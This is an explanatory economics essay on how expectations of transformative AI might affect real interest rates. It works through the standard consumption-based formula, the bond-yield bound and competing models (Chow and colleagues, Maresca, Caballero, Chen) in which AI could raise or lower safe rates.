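# Separating AI expectations from the known causes of falling real interest rates

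## Real interest rates, their long fall and the question about AI

The real interest rate is the nominal rate, the one written into a loan, minus expected inflation. It measures what a lender gains in goods and services. Real rates in rich countries fell for decades before 2020, until some governments could borrow for fifty years at rates below zero, and they have since risen part of the way back. Some economists treat the level of these rates as evidence of whether investors expect transformative AI, meaning AI that greatly speeds economic growth or threatens human survival. But ageing populations, foreign central banks' bond buying, scarce safe assets, government debt, inequality and slower growth also move these rates, so any effect of AI is mixed with theirs.

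### Real rates and bond prices

If a woman lends $100 for a year at 5% and prices rise 2% over that year, she gets back $105, which buys what about $102.94 bought on the day she lent. Her real return is therefore 2.9%. Subtracting inflation from the interest rate gives 3%, which is close enough for most purposes. Nobody knows future inflation when a loan begins, so an economist who starts from a nominal rate has to estimate the inflation lenders expected.

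Inflation-linked government bonds remove most of that guesswork. Payments on the US version, Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), rise with consumer prices, so their yield is already a real rate. In early December 2026 the ordinary ten-year Treasury bond yielded 5.07% and the ten-year TIPS 2.91%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). The gap of 2.16 percentage points is the "breakeven" inflation rate, at which the two bonds would pay the same.

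A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns by paying today's price and holding the bond to the end. Because the promised payments stay the same, a lower price means a higher yield. A bond that promises a single payment in one year, worth $100 at today's prices, costs $99.01 if it yields 1% and $97.09 if it yields 3%. If the same payment is due in thirty years, the bond costs $74.19 at 1% and $41.20 at 3%. The two-point rise in yield lowers the price of the one-year bond by about 2% and the price of the thirty-year bond by about 44%.

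### How saving and investment set the real rate

Savers supply funds, firms and governments borrow them, and the real interest rate settles where the two amounts match. For example, a country might have a national income of $1,000 billion. At a real rate of *r* per cent, its people save 160 + 20*r* billion dollars a year, since some save more when the return is higher. Its firms want to invest 220 − 10*r* billion, since fewer projects are worthwhile when borrowing costs more. The two are equal at *r* = 2, when each is $200 billion. If people then live longer and save an extra $30 billion a year for retirement at every rate, saving becomes 190 + 20*r* and the real rate falls to 1 per cent.

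Economists often describe the same process using totals instead of yearly flows. Past saving adds up to wealth, which people hold as assets such as government bonds, houses and company shares. Asset demand is the wealth they want to hold, and asset supply is the stock of government debt and private assets available. When asset demand grows faster than supply, buyers bid up prices, which lowers yields. A government that runs a deficit adds to supply and pushes the real rate up, while a foreign central bank that buys Treasuries for its reserves adds to demand and pushes the rate down.

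AI already affects real interest rates through investment, regardless of what people expect in the distant future. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) puts capital spending by the five largest investors in data centres at $200 billion in 2024, with a projected rise to nearly $1 trillion by 2027. Total US private investment is about $5.5 trillion. On its own, this demand for funds would raise real rates. But private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of US output since 2018, because housing investment has shrunk while data centre investment has grown. The bank's economists judge the net effect so far to be moderate.

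### The fall and the partial recovery

*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) attributes the fall in interest rates in the 1980s and 1990s mainly to people expecting less inflation. In the 2000s and 2010s, the cause was generally a fall in the natural rate, or r\*, which is the short-term real rate expected to prevail once temporary shocks have passed. No market quotes r\*, so economists estimate it. One estimate, based on a survey of professional forecasters, fell by a little over two percentage points before the pandemic and then rose by one point between 2020 and 2025.

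Market yields swung much further. The ten-year TIPS yield hit a record high of 4.41% in January 2000, according to Trading Economics' *10 Year TIPS Yield* (2026). It was 2.29% in January 2003, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2025). In March 2022 it was still below −1%, and the thirty-year yield was also negative. In the autumn of 2021 the British government sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%. At that yield, a buyer who holds the bond for fifty years gets back about 30 pence of purchasing power for every pound paid.

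Real yields then rose. Both the ten-year and the thirty-year US real yields ended 2022 at about 1.6%. The ten-year was at 1.79% in late February 2026, averaged 2.78% in October in the 2026 update of the same FRED series, and in December reached the 2.91% already mentioned. In August the US Treasury sold thirty-year TIPS at 2.973%, the highest yield at such an auction since 2001, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). The ten-year real yield is now above its level of early 2003 but still 1.5 percentage points below its 2000 peak.

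The rapid rise in yields in 2026 is a partly separate matter. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, showed in September that most of the rise in ten-year Treasury yields since late February came from real yields and little from expected inflation. In October, the housing economist Tom Lawler compared three models and traced much of the year's rise to higher expected short-term rates (EconoTimes, *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise*, 2026). That fits a central bank fighting inflation at least as well as it fits investors preparing for an AI boom.

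The evidence from abroad is thinner but points the same way. Christensen and Rudebusch note that r\* appears to have risen in many countries in the 2020s. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reports in *AI抛售风暴之下，市场交易逻辑从抗通胀转向防经济放缓* (2026) that a global index of inflation-linked bonds lost 1.91% in November 2026 while ordinary government bonds lost 0.43%, the widest monthly gap since December 2022. The US breakeven rate fell from 2.36% to 2.15% in the same month, so investors were lowering their inflation expectations while real yields rose. They were also selling AI shares heavily, so it is hard to attribute that month's rise in real yields to growing faith in AI.

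### The argument from low rates

The idea of using real rates to measure expectations of AI took its current form in *AGI and the EMH*, a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish. The initials stand for artificial general intelligence and the efficient market hypothesis, the view that prices already reflect all public information. The argument starts from consumption smoothing, people's wish to spread their spending over time. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be far richer in twenty years, or if they expect humanity to be extinct by then. If either belief were widespread, people would save less and long-term real rates would rise, by an amount that a standard formula can estimate. Thirty- to fifty-year real rates were low, so investors did not seem to hold either belief.

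Chow and colleagues offered two readings. Either investors are right that transformative AI is unlikely within thirty to fifty years, or they are badly underestimating how soon it will come. In the second case, long-term bonds are far too expensive, and anyone who knows better can profit by betting against them. The post roughly estimated the possible profit. For each percentage point that yields rise, a bond's price falls by a percentage about equal to its duration, a measure in years of how long the holder waits for the money. Privately held US Treasuries had an average duration of about four years and were worth some $17 trillion, so a three-point rise would cost their holders 12%, or about $2 trillion. The loss on bonds with more than ten years to run would be around $1 trillion. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had written publicly about making such a bet, but Chow and colleagues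 leaned towards the first reading, since professional investors seldom pass up profits that large.

The post became a paper that November, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), which added evidence that higher expected growth goes with higher real rates. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) had already used the argument, citing a one-year real rate of 1.2% as "utterly at odds" with AGI arriving in the next twenty years.

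Halperin still held to the conclusion after rates had risen. In a March 2026 interview, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he said that the thirty-year real rate, then 2.75%, was the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. He thought growth of 30% a year, the paper's benchmark for transformative AI, would push it far higher. He was more cautious about milder booms and conceded that an expected growth rate of 5% would be hard to detect from interest rates.

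### How a low rate could conceal an AI effect

Both readings assume we know what the real rate would be if nobody expected transformative AI. Chow and colleagues' own model gives reason to doubt this. With the probability of transformative AI set to zero, it gave a thirty-year real rate of 2.8%, when the actual rate was 1.6%. They attribute the gap to the model's simplicity, since it omits factors such as saving as a precaution against bad times. But if omitted factors can hold the rate more than a percentage point below the model's prediction, they can also hide an AI effect of about that size.

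In the imaginary country, longer lives had lowered the real rate from 2% to 1%. If some of its people then come to expect great wealth from AI and save $15 billion a year less, saving becomes 175 + 20*r* and the rate rises to 1.5%. An economist who sees that this is still below the old 2% and concludes that nobody is thinking about AI would be wrong, because AI expectations have raised the rate by half a percentage point.

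Chow and colleagues acknowledged that slower population growth, longer retirement and ageing also influence real rates, but argued that growth of 30% a year would outweigh them all. That depends on how likely investors think such growth is. In the paper's model, a 50% chance of transformative AI within five years raises the thirty-year real rate by 13 points, which is too much for ageing to hide. A 20% chance by 2043 raises it by 1.1 points and a 10% chance by only half a point. Effects that small would be hard to distinguish from the two-point fall and one-point rise in the survey estimate of r\*. The low rates of 2022 were therefore good evidence against a widespread belief that transformative AI was imminent, but much weaker evidence about whether investors gave it a one-in-ten chance within twenty years.

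Heavier government borrowing and tighter monetary policy have both pushed real rates up since 2020, and a careless reader could mistake this rise for a sign of AI optimism. Even whether AI would raise or lower real rates is in dispute. The economist Caleb Maresca built a model in which transformative AI pushes the safe rate close to zero while growth rises from 2% to 11% (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026).

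Expectations of AI cannot have caused the long fall in real rates, because the fall ended before investors turned their attention to AI. Christensen and Rudebusch date that attention from the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. US Google searches for "artificial intelligence" were low before then and climbed quickly afterwards. Earlier milestones, such as Google's unveiling of its LaMDA model in May 2021, drew little attention outside the research community. The four market-based estimates of r\* that they track had already reached their lows in 2020 or 2021. Much of the rebound also came too early for AI expectations to explain it, since the thirty-year real rate rose by two points during 2022 and ChatGPT was not launched until the end of November.

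The older forces still matter to the AI question because any effect of AI starts from the level of rates they set. It is unclear whether they mask an effect of AI on today's rates, and whether AI accounts for any of the rise since 2020. Answering these two questions takes five steps.

1. Work out what expectations of transformative AI should do to real rates, in which direction and by how much, and under which assumptions the answer changes.
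2. Choose the rate to measure. A long bond's yield includes a term premium, the extra return investors want for the risk of holding it rather than a series of short bonds, and that premium can move for reasons unrelated to AI.
3. Estimate how far each known driver has moved the chosen rate, and when.
4. Subtract those estimates from the actual change and examine the residual, which contains every mistake made in the third step along with any AI effect.
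5. Look for movements that the slow forces could not produce. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), for example, track bond yields around the release dates of new AI models. Comparisons between short and long maturities, or between bonds and shares, offer further tests.

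## Why expected AI should raise real rates in the standard model

The effect that expectations of AI should have on real rates depends on how people weigh spending now against spending later. Chow and colleagues base their argument on economists' standard equation for that choice, which has four terms: impatience, the risk of dying, the expected growth of consumption, and uncertainty about that growth. Transformative AI could change all of them except impatience.

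### Deriving the formula

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to consume one more unit of goods this year or lend it at a real rate *r* and consume the proceeds next year. The value of an extra unit to her depends on how much she already consumes. Economists usually assume that this value is C^(−γ), where C is her yearly consumption and γ (gamma) measures her aversion to uneven consumption. Doubling her consumption halves the value of an extra unit if γ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2.

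Lending the unit costs her C₀^(−γ) this year. Next year she gets back exp(*r*) units, where exp(x) is the number e raised to the power x, the usual way to write interest that compounds continuously. She values those units less because they come late, and impatience shrinks them by a factor of exp(−ρ). She may also be dead by then. If δ is the yearly risk of death, her chance of surviving the year is exp(−δ). In the argument about AI, δ is the yearly risk that humanity goes extinct. She keeps lending until the last unit she lends is worth exactly what it cost her:

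C₀^(−γ) = exp(*r*) × exp(−ρ − δ) × E[C₁^(−γ)]

Here C₁ is next year's consumption and E means the average over everything that might happen to it. Rearranging gives

exp(−*r*) = E[exp(−ρ − δ) × (C₁/C₀)^(−γ)]

The left side is today's price of a bond that pays one unit next year. The term in square brackets is the stochastic discount factor, the value today of one unit of consumption in a given future state. The price of a safe bond is the average of this factor across future states.

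If consumption is certain to grow at a rate *g*, then (C₁/C₀)^(−γ) is exp(−γ*g*), and taking logarithms gives *r* = ρ + δ + γ*g*. If growth instead follows a bell curve with mean *g* and standard deviation σ, the average rises to exp(−γ*g* + ½γ²σ²), and the formula becomes

*r* = ρ + δ + γ*g* − ½γ²σ²

The last term is precautionary saving. Suppose γ is 2, the woman consumes 100 this year, and next year she will consume either 90.5 or 110.5 with equal probability. An extra unit next year would be worth 1.22 times as much to her as one today in the lean case and 0.82 times as much in the good case. The average is 1.02, so uncertainty alone makes saving 2% more valuable, and she will lend at a rate two percentage points lower.

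With ρ at 1%, γ at 2, no extinction risk and little uncertainty, the real rate is 5% if growth is 2% a year, 11% if growth is 5%, and 61% if growth is 30%. In *AGI and the EMH*, Halperin and colleagues used a γ of 1, which gives a rate of 31% for 30% growth, and noted that real rates in their data had never gone above 5%. Each percentage point of yearly extinction risk adds a percentage point to the rate, whatever γ is.

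At 2% growth, which few people expect the economy to exceed, the formula gives a real rate of 5%, but the ten-year TIPS yield is 2.91%. Part of the reason is that people cannot fully insure themselves against losing a job or falling ill, so they save as protection. Chow and colleagues cite a model by Iván Werning in which this kind of risk lowers the real rate, but another point of growth still adds γ points. The formula is therefore a better guide to changes in rates than to their level.

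### What a probability of AI does to a yield

Investors at most think it possible that AI will bring 30% growth. Putting average growth into the formula greatly overstates the effect of that possibility on long-term rates. A one-in-five chance of 30% growth, with 2% otherwise, averages 7.6%, which would raise the rate by 11 points if γ is 2. But investors who are unsure which future they face average a long bond's value across the possible futures, so a one-in-five chance of explosive growth can lower that value by at most a fifth.

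Let P be the price of a bond that pays out in *h* years, if everyone were sure that AI's extreme outcomes would not arrive before then. Let *p* be the chance that they do. The bond cannot be worth less than nothing in the futures where AI arrives, so its price is at least (1 − *p*) × P. Since a yield is −ln(price)/*h*, the prospect of AI raises it by at most

−ln(1 − *p*) / *h*

If a thirty-year bond would yield 2.5% without AI, a promise of $100 costs $47.24. A 20% chance that the payment turns out worthless lowers the price to $37.79 and raises the yield to 3.24%, an increase of 74 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The same chance raises the yield on a ten-year bond by about 2.2 percentage points.

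A bond's payment is worthless if nobody is alive to collect it, and nearly worthless if everyone is so rich that another $100 makes no difference. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi show that the two cases have the same effect on bond prices, so an economist cannot tell from a yield alone whether investors fear extinction or expect abundance. She also cannot tell how extreme the expected abundance is, because a bond that is nearly worthless at 30% growth has almost no value left to lose at 300%.

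The bound also implies that if AI expectations accounted for a full percentage point of today's thirty-year real yield, investors would have to think there was at least a 26% chance of an extreme outcome within thirty years. This assumes that the prospect of AI does not change what investors expect if AI fails to arrive, which is not always true.

The effect on yields also depends on timing. If the whole 20% chance falls within the next ten years, it adds 2.2 percentage points to the ten-year yield, 0.74 to the thirty-year yield and 0.45 to the fifty-year yield, because longer bonds spread the same one-off risk over more years. If the hazard is instead a constant 1% a year, all three yields rise by about one point, because a bond with three times the maturity carries roughly three times the risk.

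This difference explains a puzzle in Chow and colleagues' figures. They give a 13-point rise for a 50% chance within five years, far above −ln(0.5)/30, which is 2.3 points. The 13-point figure fits if the risk continues at the same pace after the fifth year. A 50% chance in every five years is a hazard of about 14% a year, and the chance of reaching year thirty without AI is then below 2%. Their 1.1-point rise for a 20% chance by 2043 also matches a steady hazard of 1.1% a year. If the risk ended in 2043 instead, the thirty-year yield could rise by no more than three-quarters of a point. Anyone who infers a probability of AI from a yield therefore has to assume something about the years after the forecast date, and that assumption can change the answer a good deal.

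Uncertainty about how much AI will speed up growth lowers yields, especially on long bonds. In Andrews and Farboodi's model, investors do not know AI's lasting contribution to growth, so any error in their guess repeats every year and compounds. The uncertainty term is then ½γ²σ² multiplied by the number of years. For example, if γ is 2 and investors expect AI to add three points to growth for twenty years, with a standard deviation of two points, the extra growth adds 6 points to the yield over those years and the uncertainty subtracts 1.6. If the standard deviation is four points, the uncertainty subtracts 6.4 and the yield falls slightly. Higher expected growth therefore does not guarantee a higher rate, as Chow and colleagues acknowledge.

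### Firms' demand for capital

The formula describes savers, but AI could also raise real rates through the firms that borrow from them. A firm that expects AI to make its equipment more productive wants to invest more at any given interest rate. In the imaginary country where longer lives had cut the real rate to 1%, saving was 190 + 20*r* billion dollars and investment 220 − 10*r* billion. If the prospect of AI leads firms to invest an extra $30 billion at every rate, investment becomes 250 − 10*r* and the real rate returns to 2%.

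The size and even the direction of this effect depend on whether AI complements workers or replaces them. *From Servers to Rates* (Melina and Villa, 2025), an International Monetary Fund study of the US economy, treats information technology, including AI hardware and software, as a separate kind of capital. If this capital complements labour, output grows strongly, inflation picks up and the natural rate rises. If it tends to replace labour, the same path of investment requires looser monetary policy, probably because machines that replace workers hold down wages and therefore spending. Melina and Villa find that information technology and labour have historically been only moderate substitutes, which is some reason to expect the natural rate to rise, but the technology they measured was mostly not AI.

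Several Federal Reserve officials also expect AI to push rates up. Fed governor Barr (2026) said in a February speech, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, that the AI boom was "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates". Vice Chair Philip Jefferson had made a similar case eleven days earlier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed Officials Say AI Productivity Boost Could Raise Neutral Rate* (2026), which noted that both men disagreed with the Trump administration and its nominee to lead the central bank.

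The Chicago Fed reports that US output per hour has been growing by about 2.5% a year, up from an average of 1.1% before the pandemic, and that the faster growth began soon after ChatGPT's launch, though perhaps by coincidence. If people expected the extra 1.4 points to last and to reach their own consumption, the formula would raise the real rate by 1.4 points with γ at 1 and by 2.8 points with γ at 2. Both increases exceed the one-point rise in the survey estimate of r\* since 2020. But fewer than four years of faster growth are weak grounds for expecting thirty more, and the Minneapolis Fed points out that the gains from past technological revolutions met frictions and took time to arrive.

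Like the data centre boom, these gains can raise rates without anyone believing in transformative AI. Ordinary AI profits can also raise rates by lifting share prices, which encourages shareholders to spend. The Minneapolis Fed lists these higher share prices as another upward pressure on rates. So even if an economist could prove that AI had raised real rates, she would still have to work out whether the cause was today's spending or a belief about the distant future.

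### Competition for future AI wealth

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, proposes a third way for AI to raise rates, with much larger effects. In his model, transformative AI arrives at an unknown date. Productivity growth then jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year, and AI takes over all human work. Wages still go to whoever controls the AI workers, and households that are richer on the day of arrival control more of them. Every household therefore has a reason to become richer than the others before that day.

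A household with $100 can lend it or buy productive capital with it. In the model only capital counts towards the household's share of the AI workers. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI arrives next year, and that the extra capital would then bring in future income worth $150 today. That prospect is worth $7.50, so nobody will lend the $100 unless the loan pays $7.50 more than the capital earns. (The example leaves out the fact that a dollar matters less to someone who is already rich.)

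Maresca took his probabilities of arrival from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting site Metaculus. He compared dividing the AI workers equally among households with dividing them in proportion to wealth.

| Forecast | One-year rate, equal shares | One-year rate, shares by wealth | Thirty-year rate, equal shares | Thirty-year rate, shares by wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 3.05% | 9.85% | 7.21% | 12.22% |
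| Metaculus | 3.07% | 16.34% | 5.66% | 12.47% |

With equal shares, the results follow Chow and colleagues' reasoning. Households expect to be rich later, so they save little and, in the early years, run down their capital. The one-year rate barely moves because AI is unlikely to arrive within a year. When shares depend on wealth, households save about 80% of output in the first year, and the one-year rate rises to between 10% and 16%. Making the shares more sensitive to wealth has little further effect.

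The rise in short-term rates far exceeds the bound because the bound assumes that AI expectations don't change the future in which AI never arrives. In Maresca's model, households cut their spending sharply now, so their consumption will grow even if AI never comes, and expected consumption growth raises the rate whatever its cause. In a forum post on the paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI*, he notes that households that had saved so much would end up consuming more than before, even without AI.

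Maresca calls the savings rates extreme and expects real-world frictions to moderate them. A bigger weakness is that the model doesn't count bonds towards a household's share of AI wealth. Real investors can sell a government bond and buy shares within minutes, so unless AI arrives without warning, owning a bond gives them nearly as good a claim on AI wealth as owning a factory. If bonds counted, lenders would need no compensation for falling behind, and the bond rate would match the return on capital, which declines as capital accumulates. Competition for AI wealth could then push rates down. The model's one-year rates of 10% are also hard to reconcile with the actual economy, where even long-term real rates are about 3%. Either few people hold the forecasters' beliefs or the competition is much weaker than in the model.

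### How far the premises hold

The claim about extinction assumes that people who fear the end of the world save less. They have a reason to, because spending today is enjoyable in every future, while savings are useful only in those where people survive. With a yearly extinction risk of 1%, though, they will ask for only one more percentage point of interest. One objection is that debts also come due only in the futures where humanity survives, so a person who borrows heavily in expectation of doom will be ruined if she is wrong. On this view, a prudent person would plan for those futures and save as before. But this leaves out the enjoyment she gets from spending today even if extinction follows. It is unknown whether real people behave this way. When Halperin and colleagues searched the literature for a link between existential risk and real rates, they found "essentially zero existing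 empirical evidence".

The result also depends on the assumption that the catastrophe kills everyone. Suppose instead there is a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that cuts everyone's consumption by 30% but leaves governments able to pay their debts. With γ at 2, an extra unit of consumption is worth about twice as much after the disaster as it is today, so people want to hold safe bonds as insurance, and the real rate falls by about one point. The same 1% chance of extinction would raise it by one point. If investors fear an AI disaster but are unsure which kind, the two effects could offset each other and leave the yield unchanged.

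The effect of expected AI on real rates also depends on whose beliefs count. Halperin and colleagues describe asset prices as roughly an average across investors, weighted by wealth. They use this to answer the objection that only a few people will gain from AI, since those few will own most of the wealth. The same averaging makes today's believers hard to detect. If investors who own a tenth of all wealth were certain that a thirty-year bond would prove worthless, and everyone else gave AI no thought, the yield would rise by only about 35 basis points. Even that may be an overestimate, because believers can move the price only as far as they can borrow or bet against bonds. In Werning's model nobody can borrow, so the person keenest to save determines the real rate, and that is unlikely to be someone who expects to be rich. Maresca similarly notes that the forecasts he uses come from people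 who follow AI closely, and probably differ a great deal from what the average household believes.

The choice of γ is the other large source of doubt. Chow and colleagues report that economists usually put the willingness to shift consumption over time, which is 1/γ, between 0.2 and 2, so γ lies between 0.5 and 5. The effect on the thirty-year real rate then ranges as follows:

| γ | Growth certain to be 5% instead of 2% | 20% chance that growth rises from 2% to 5% after year 15 | 20% chance that growth rises from 2% to 30% after year 15 |
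|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 points | 14 basis points | 64 basis points |
| 1 | 3 points | 25 basis points | 73 basis points |
| 2 | 6 points | 42 basis points | 74 basis points |
| 5 | 15 points | 66 basis points | 74 basis points |

If a moderate boom is certain, its effect on real rates depends almost entirely on γ. But γ hardly matters for a small chance of explosive growth, because the bond loses nearly all its value in that future at any plausible γ. A sceptic therefore cannot dismiss the explosive case by choosing a low γ. The moderate case is much harder to estimate, because a one-in-five chance of 5% growth could add between 14 and 66 basis points, depending on γ.

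Finally, growth raises rates only if it makes an extra unit of consumption worth less, and richer people may still want more. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth "is not really one thing". A tenth identical television is worth little to its owner, but a new medical treatment may be worth a great deal. Chow and colleagues cite work by the economist Philip Trammell showing that a steady supply of new goods can keep an extra unit valuable no matter how rich people become. Growth may also fail to raise rates if people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', since growth that lifts everyone equally gives nobody a reason to save less. Andrews and Farboodi report that the June 2026 version of Chow and colleagues' paper still lists both cases as exceptions. In either case, expected growth would not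 change real rates, but expected extinction would still raise them. A low real rate would then be evidence that few investors fear extinction, but it would not show whether they expect abundance.

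## Models in which AI expectations lower real rates

The standard formula assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same pace as the economy. If AI makes some people richer and others poorer, the safe rate depends on the expected consumption growth of whoever buys safe bonds. With impatience at 1% a year and γ at 2, a saver who expects her own consumption to grow by 2% a year will lend at 5%. If she expects it to shrink by 0.5% a year, she will lend at 0%, however fast the economy grows.

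Economists have proposed several models of this kind to explain why US bond yields fell around the releases of major AI models, as Andrews and Farboodi found. In the standard model, the fall would suggest investors had come to expect slower growth or a smaller chance of extinction, which would be a surprising response to better AI.

### Workers who can save only in bonds

In Caleb Maresca's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), some people own shares and other risky assets, while others live on their wages and have no access to risky markets. When AI automates most human labour, the owners grow richer and the workers' labour loses value. The workers save more "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power", as Maresca is quoted in *AI could send interest rates higher*, a July 2026 Blockworks newsletter. Their savings go into bonds and drive the safe rate down to about zero. His 2025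 paper had the opposite result, with a race for AI wealth pushing one-year rates above 10%.

According to the abstract of Maresca's paper, reprinted by Marginal Revolution, the interest rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11% a year. The equity premium, the extra return on shares over safe bonds, widens from 6% to over 20%. Yet the effect on yields is small and negative at every maturity, even if AI spreads very fast. These results are consistent if the near-zero rate prevails only after AI has transformed the economy, because today's thirty-year yield also reflects the years before the transformation and the chance that it never happens. Maresca's model is therefore a better explanation of why AI expectations might fail to raise yields than of a large fall in yields.

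A high equity premium does not imply high share prices. If investors require a 20% return and dividends grow at the same 11% rate as output, a share is worth about eleven times its yearly dividend, or 1/(0.20 − 0.11). That is a much lower multiple than American shares have today, although dividends could be far larger by then.

In Maresca's 2025 model, people compete for capital and avoid loans. In the 2026 model, workers cannot buy capital, so they compete for bonds. Blockworks quotes him as saying the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

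The 2026 result requires people who live on wages to have enough savings to move the bond market. That is doubtful, because households that own no shares usually have little wealth, and a worker who fears automation can easily buy an index fund. Andrews and Farboodi do cite earlier research in which different people price safe and risky assets. Workers also cannot sell their future wages to buy shares. But much of their retirement savings is in pension funds, which hold shares as well as bonds.

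### Capital owners who save more as they get richer

Safe rates can also fall without anyone becoming poorer. In the model of Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, wages eventually rise, and the rate falls because AI shifts income to people who save more as they grow richer. Workers spend their entire wage. Capitalists own all the assets and value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it can buy, so the wealthier they are, the lower the return they will accept. In the long run the interest rate is

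ρ / (1 + θW)

where ρ is impatience, W is the capitalists' wealth and θ (theta) measures how much they value wealth for its own sake. If ρ is 4% and θW is one-third, the rate is 3%. If their wealth triples, θW becomes 1 and the rate falls to 2%. If θ is zero, the rate stays at ρ however rich they become.

AI makes that much wealth possible. Normally each extra machine earns less than the one before, because there are only so many workers to run the machines. AI capital does workers' tasks, so firms can add both machines and artificial workers. Over a wide range of capital levels, the return on capital then stops falling, while the return that capitalists require keeps falling as their wealth grows. The economy can therefore settle either at a low level of capital or at a much higher one, where interest rates are lower. Wages are higher there too, because each worker has more conventional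 equipment to use, although workers receive a smaller share of total income.

The economy moves from the low level to the high one only if investors overestimate the return on capital for long enough. Their optimism raises share prices, firms respond by investing more, and capitalists cut consumption to fund the investment. This pushes the real interest rate up, according to the abstract of the current version of Caballero's paper. The optimism then fades as returns disappoint. If investors start by correcting a quarter of their error each year and learn more slowly as evidence builds up, half the error remains after four years and a quarter after twelve. If firms have installed enough capital by then, share valuations fall back but the capital stays, and the economy goes on to the high level. Otherwise, the boom collapses.

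In the January 2026 version of the paper, Caballero described the boom as rational but fragile, lasting only as long as investors' beliefs stayed coordinated. He emphasised that the capitalists' growing wealth lowers the return they require. In Andrews and Farboodi's summary of his argument, AI gains raise saving and lower interest rates. In the June version, saving rises and rates fall after a successful boom, but rates rise during the boom itself.

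Long-term yields could fall while short-term rates rise. Suppose the safe rate is now 3%, and investors expect a boom that keeps it at 4% for ten years, followed by twenty years at 2%. If a thirty-year yield is the average of the expected short rates, it falls to about 2.7%, even though the ten-year yield rises to 4%. But if investors see an even chance that the boom will fail after ten years and the rate will return to 3% instead of falling to 2%, the thirty-year yield stays at 3%. Caballero describes his own numerical examples as illustrations, not estimates, so his model does not estimate the size of the effect on actual yields.

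Good evidence that richer households save a larger share of their income supports Caballero's assumption about saving. There is less reason to be confident that the economy could move to a high-capital state, since nobody has yet observed one.

Andrews and Farboodi also mention that good news about future technology can lower rates by leading firms to delay investment. A firm that cannot resell a specialised machine may put off buying one until better AI arrives, and meanwhile it borrows less. But firms are spending heavily on data centres, so delay does not currently seem to be the main response to AI.

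### Investors who insure against displacement

Investors may also buy safe bonds because they fear that AI will make them poorer even as the economy grows. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models a small chance each year of an AI "singularity" that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical investor's share of it, so her consumption falls by 25%. The gains go to founders and early backers, whose private stakes she cannot buy. Her best available insurance is publicly traded AI stocks, whose share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32% if the singularity happens.

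With γ at 4 and a 1% yearly chance of a singularity, investors pay 26.5 times yearly dividends for AI shares and 13.3 times for other shares. If the chance were zero, both would cost about 9.5 times dividends. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write almost all of the paper apart from the preface. He notes there that one proposition is incorrect as written. The error concerns whether investors would want to block AI and does not affect the share prices.

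Chen doesn't report a safe interest rate, but his equation for how investors value future payments implies one. An extra unit of consumption is worth about 3.2 times as much to the investor after displacement, so a bond that pays out then is valuable to her. A 1% yearly chance of displacement lowers the implied safe rate from 12.8% to 10.4%. Both figures are far above real-world rates because people with a γ of 4 and steadily growing consumption are very reluctant to lend, so only the 2.4-point fall is informative. With γ at 2, the same chance lowers the rate by about 0.8 points.

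Chen's model also implies that AI shares should earn about three percentage points less than safe bonds on average, because investors hold them as insurance. In Maresca's 2026 model, the equity premium rises above 20%. The results differ because Chen's investors can buy listed AI shares and bid up their price, while Maresca's workers cannot.

The possibility of extinction weakens the effect, because neither bonds nor shares protect against it. If one in five singularities ended in extinction, the safe rate would fall by 1.7 percentage points instead of 2.4. If more than about two-thirds did, the rate would rise.

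Chen's result also requires that the typical investor becomes poorer. If AI more than doubled total consumption while halving the investor's share, she would be better off and the safe rate would rise. Chen considers a larger singularity that multiplies total consumption by ten but cuts the investor's share to a twentieth of its former size, which halves her consumption. A 30% tax on the AI owners' consumption, paid out to everyone else, would raise her consumption to 3.5 times its original level, even if 27% of the money were wasted. Investors who expect governments to share the gains like this would have no reason to insure against displacement. The effect of AI on safe rates may therefore depend on what tax policy investors expect.

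### New products and longer lives

The case for higher rates also weakens if growth brings new or better goods. In a January 2025 post that Marginal Revolution quoted, the economist Nicholas Decker suggests that if goods become much better at the same price, a dollar will bring more enjoyment in the future than it does today. People will then want to save more, and rates could fall as AGI approaches.

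Better quality alone has this effect only if γ is below 1. Suppose a new television is as good as two old ones at the same price. A dollar then buys twice as much television, measured in old sets, but viewers who already have twice as much place less value on each additional unit. If γ is 2, each unit is worth a quarter of what it was, so the dollar is worth half as much to them. If γ is 1, the dollar's value is unchanged, and if γ is below 1, it rises. Decker's argument therefore holds for only a small part of the plausible range of γ.

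Trammell's work and a model by the economist Scanlon consider entirely new kinds of product, which make a stronger case for lower rates. In a simple version of such a model, people spread their spending evenly over all available products, so the value of an extra dollar depends on how much they already spend on each one. The growth term in the formula is then γ times the difference between the growth rate of spending and that of the number of products. With impatience at 1%, γ at 2 and spending growth of 5% a year, the safe rate is 11% if no new products appear and 1% if the number of products also grows by 5% a year.

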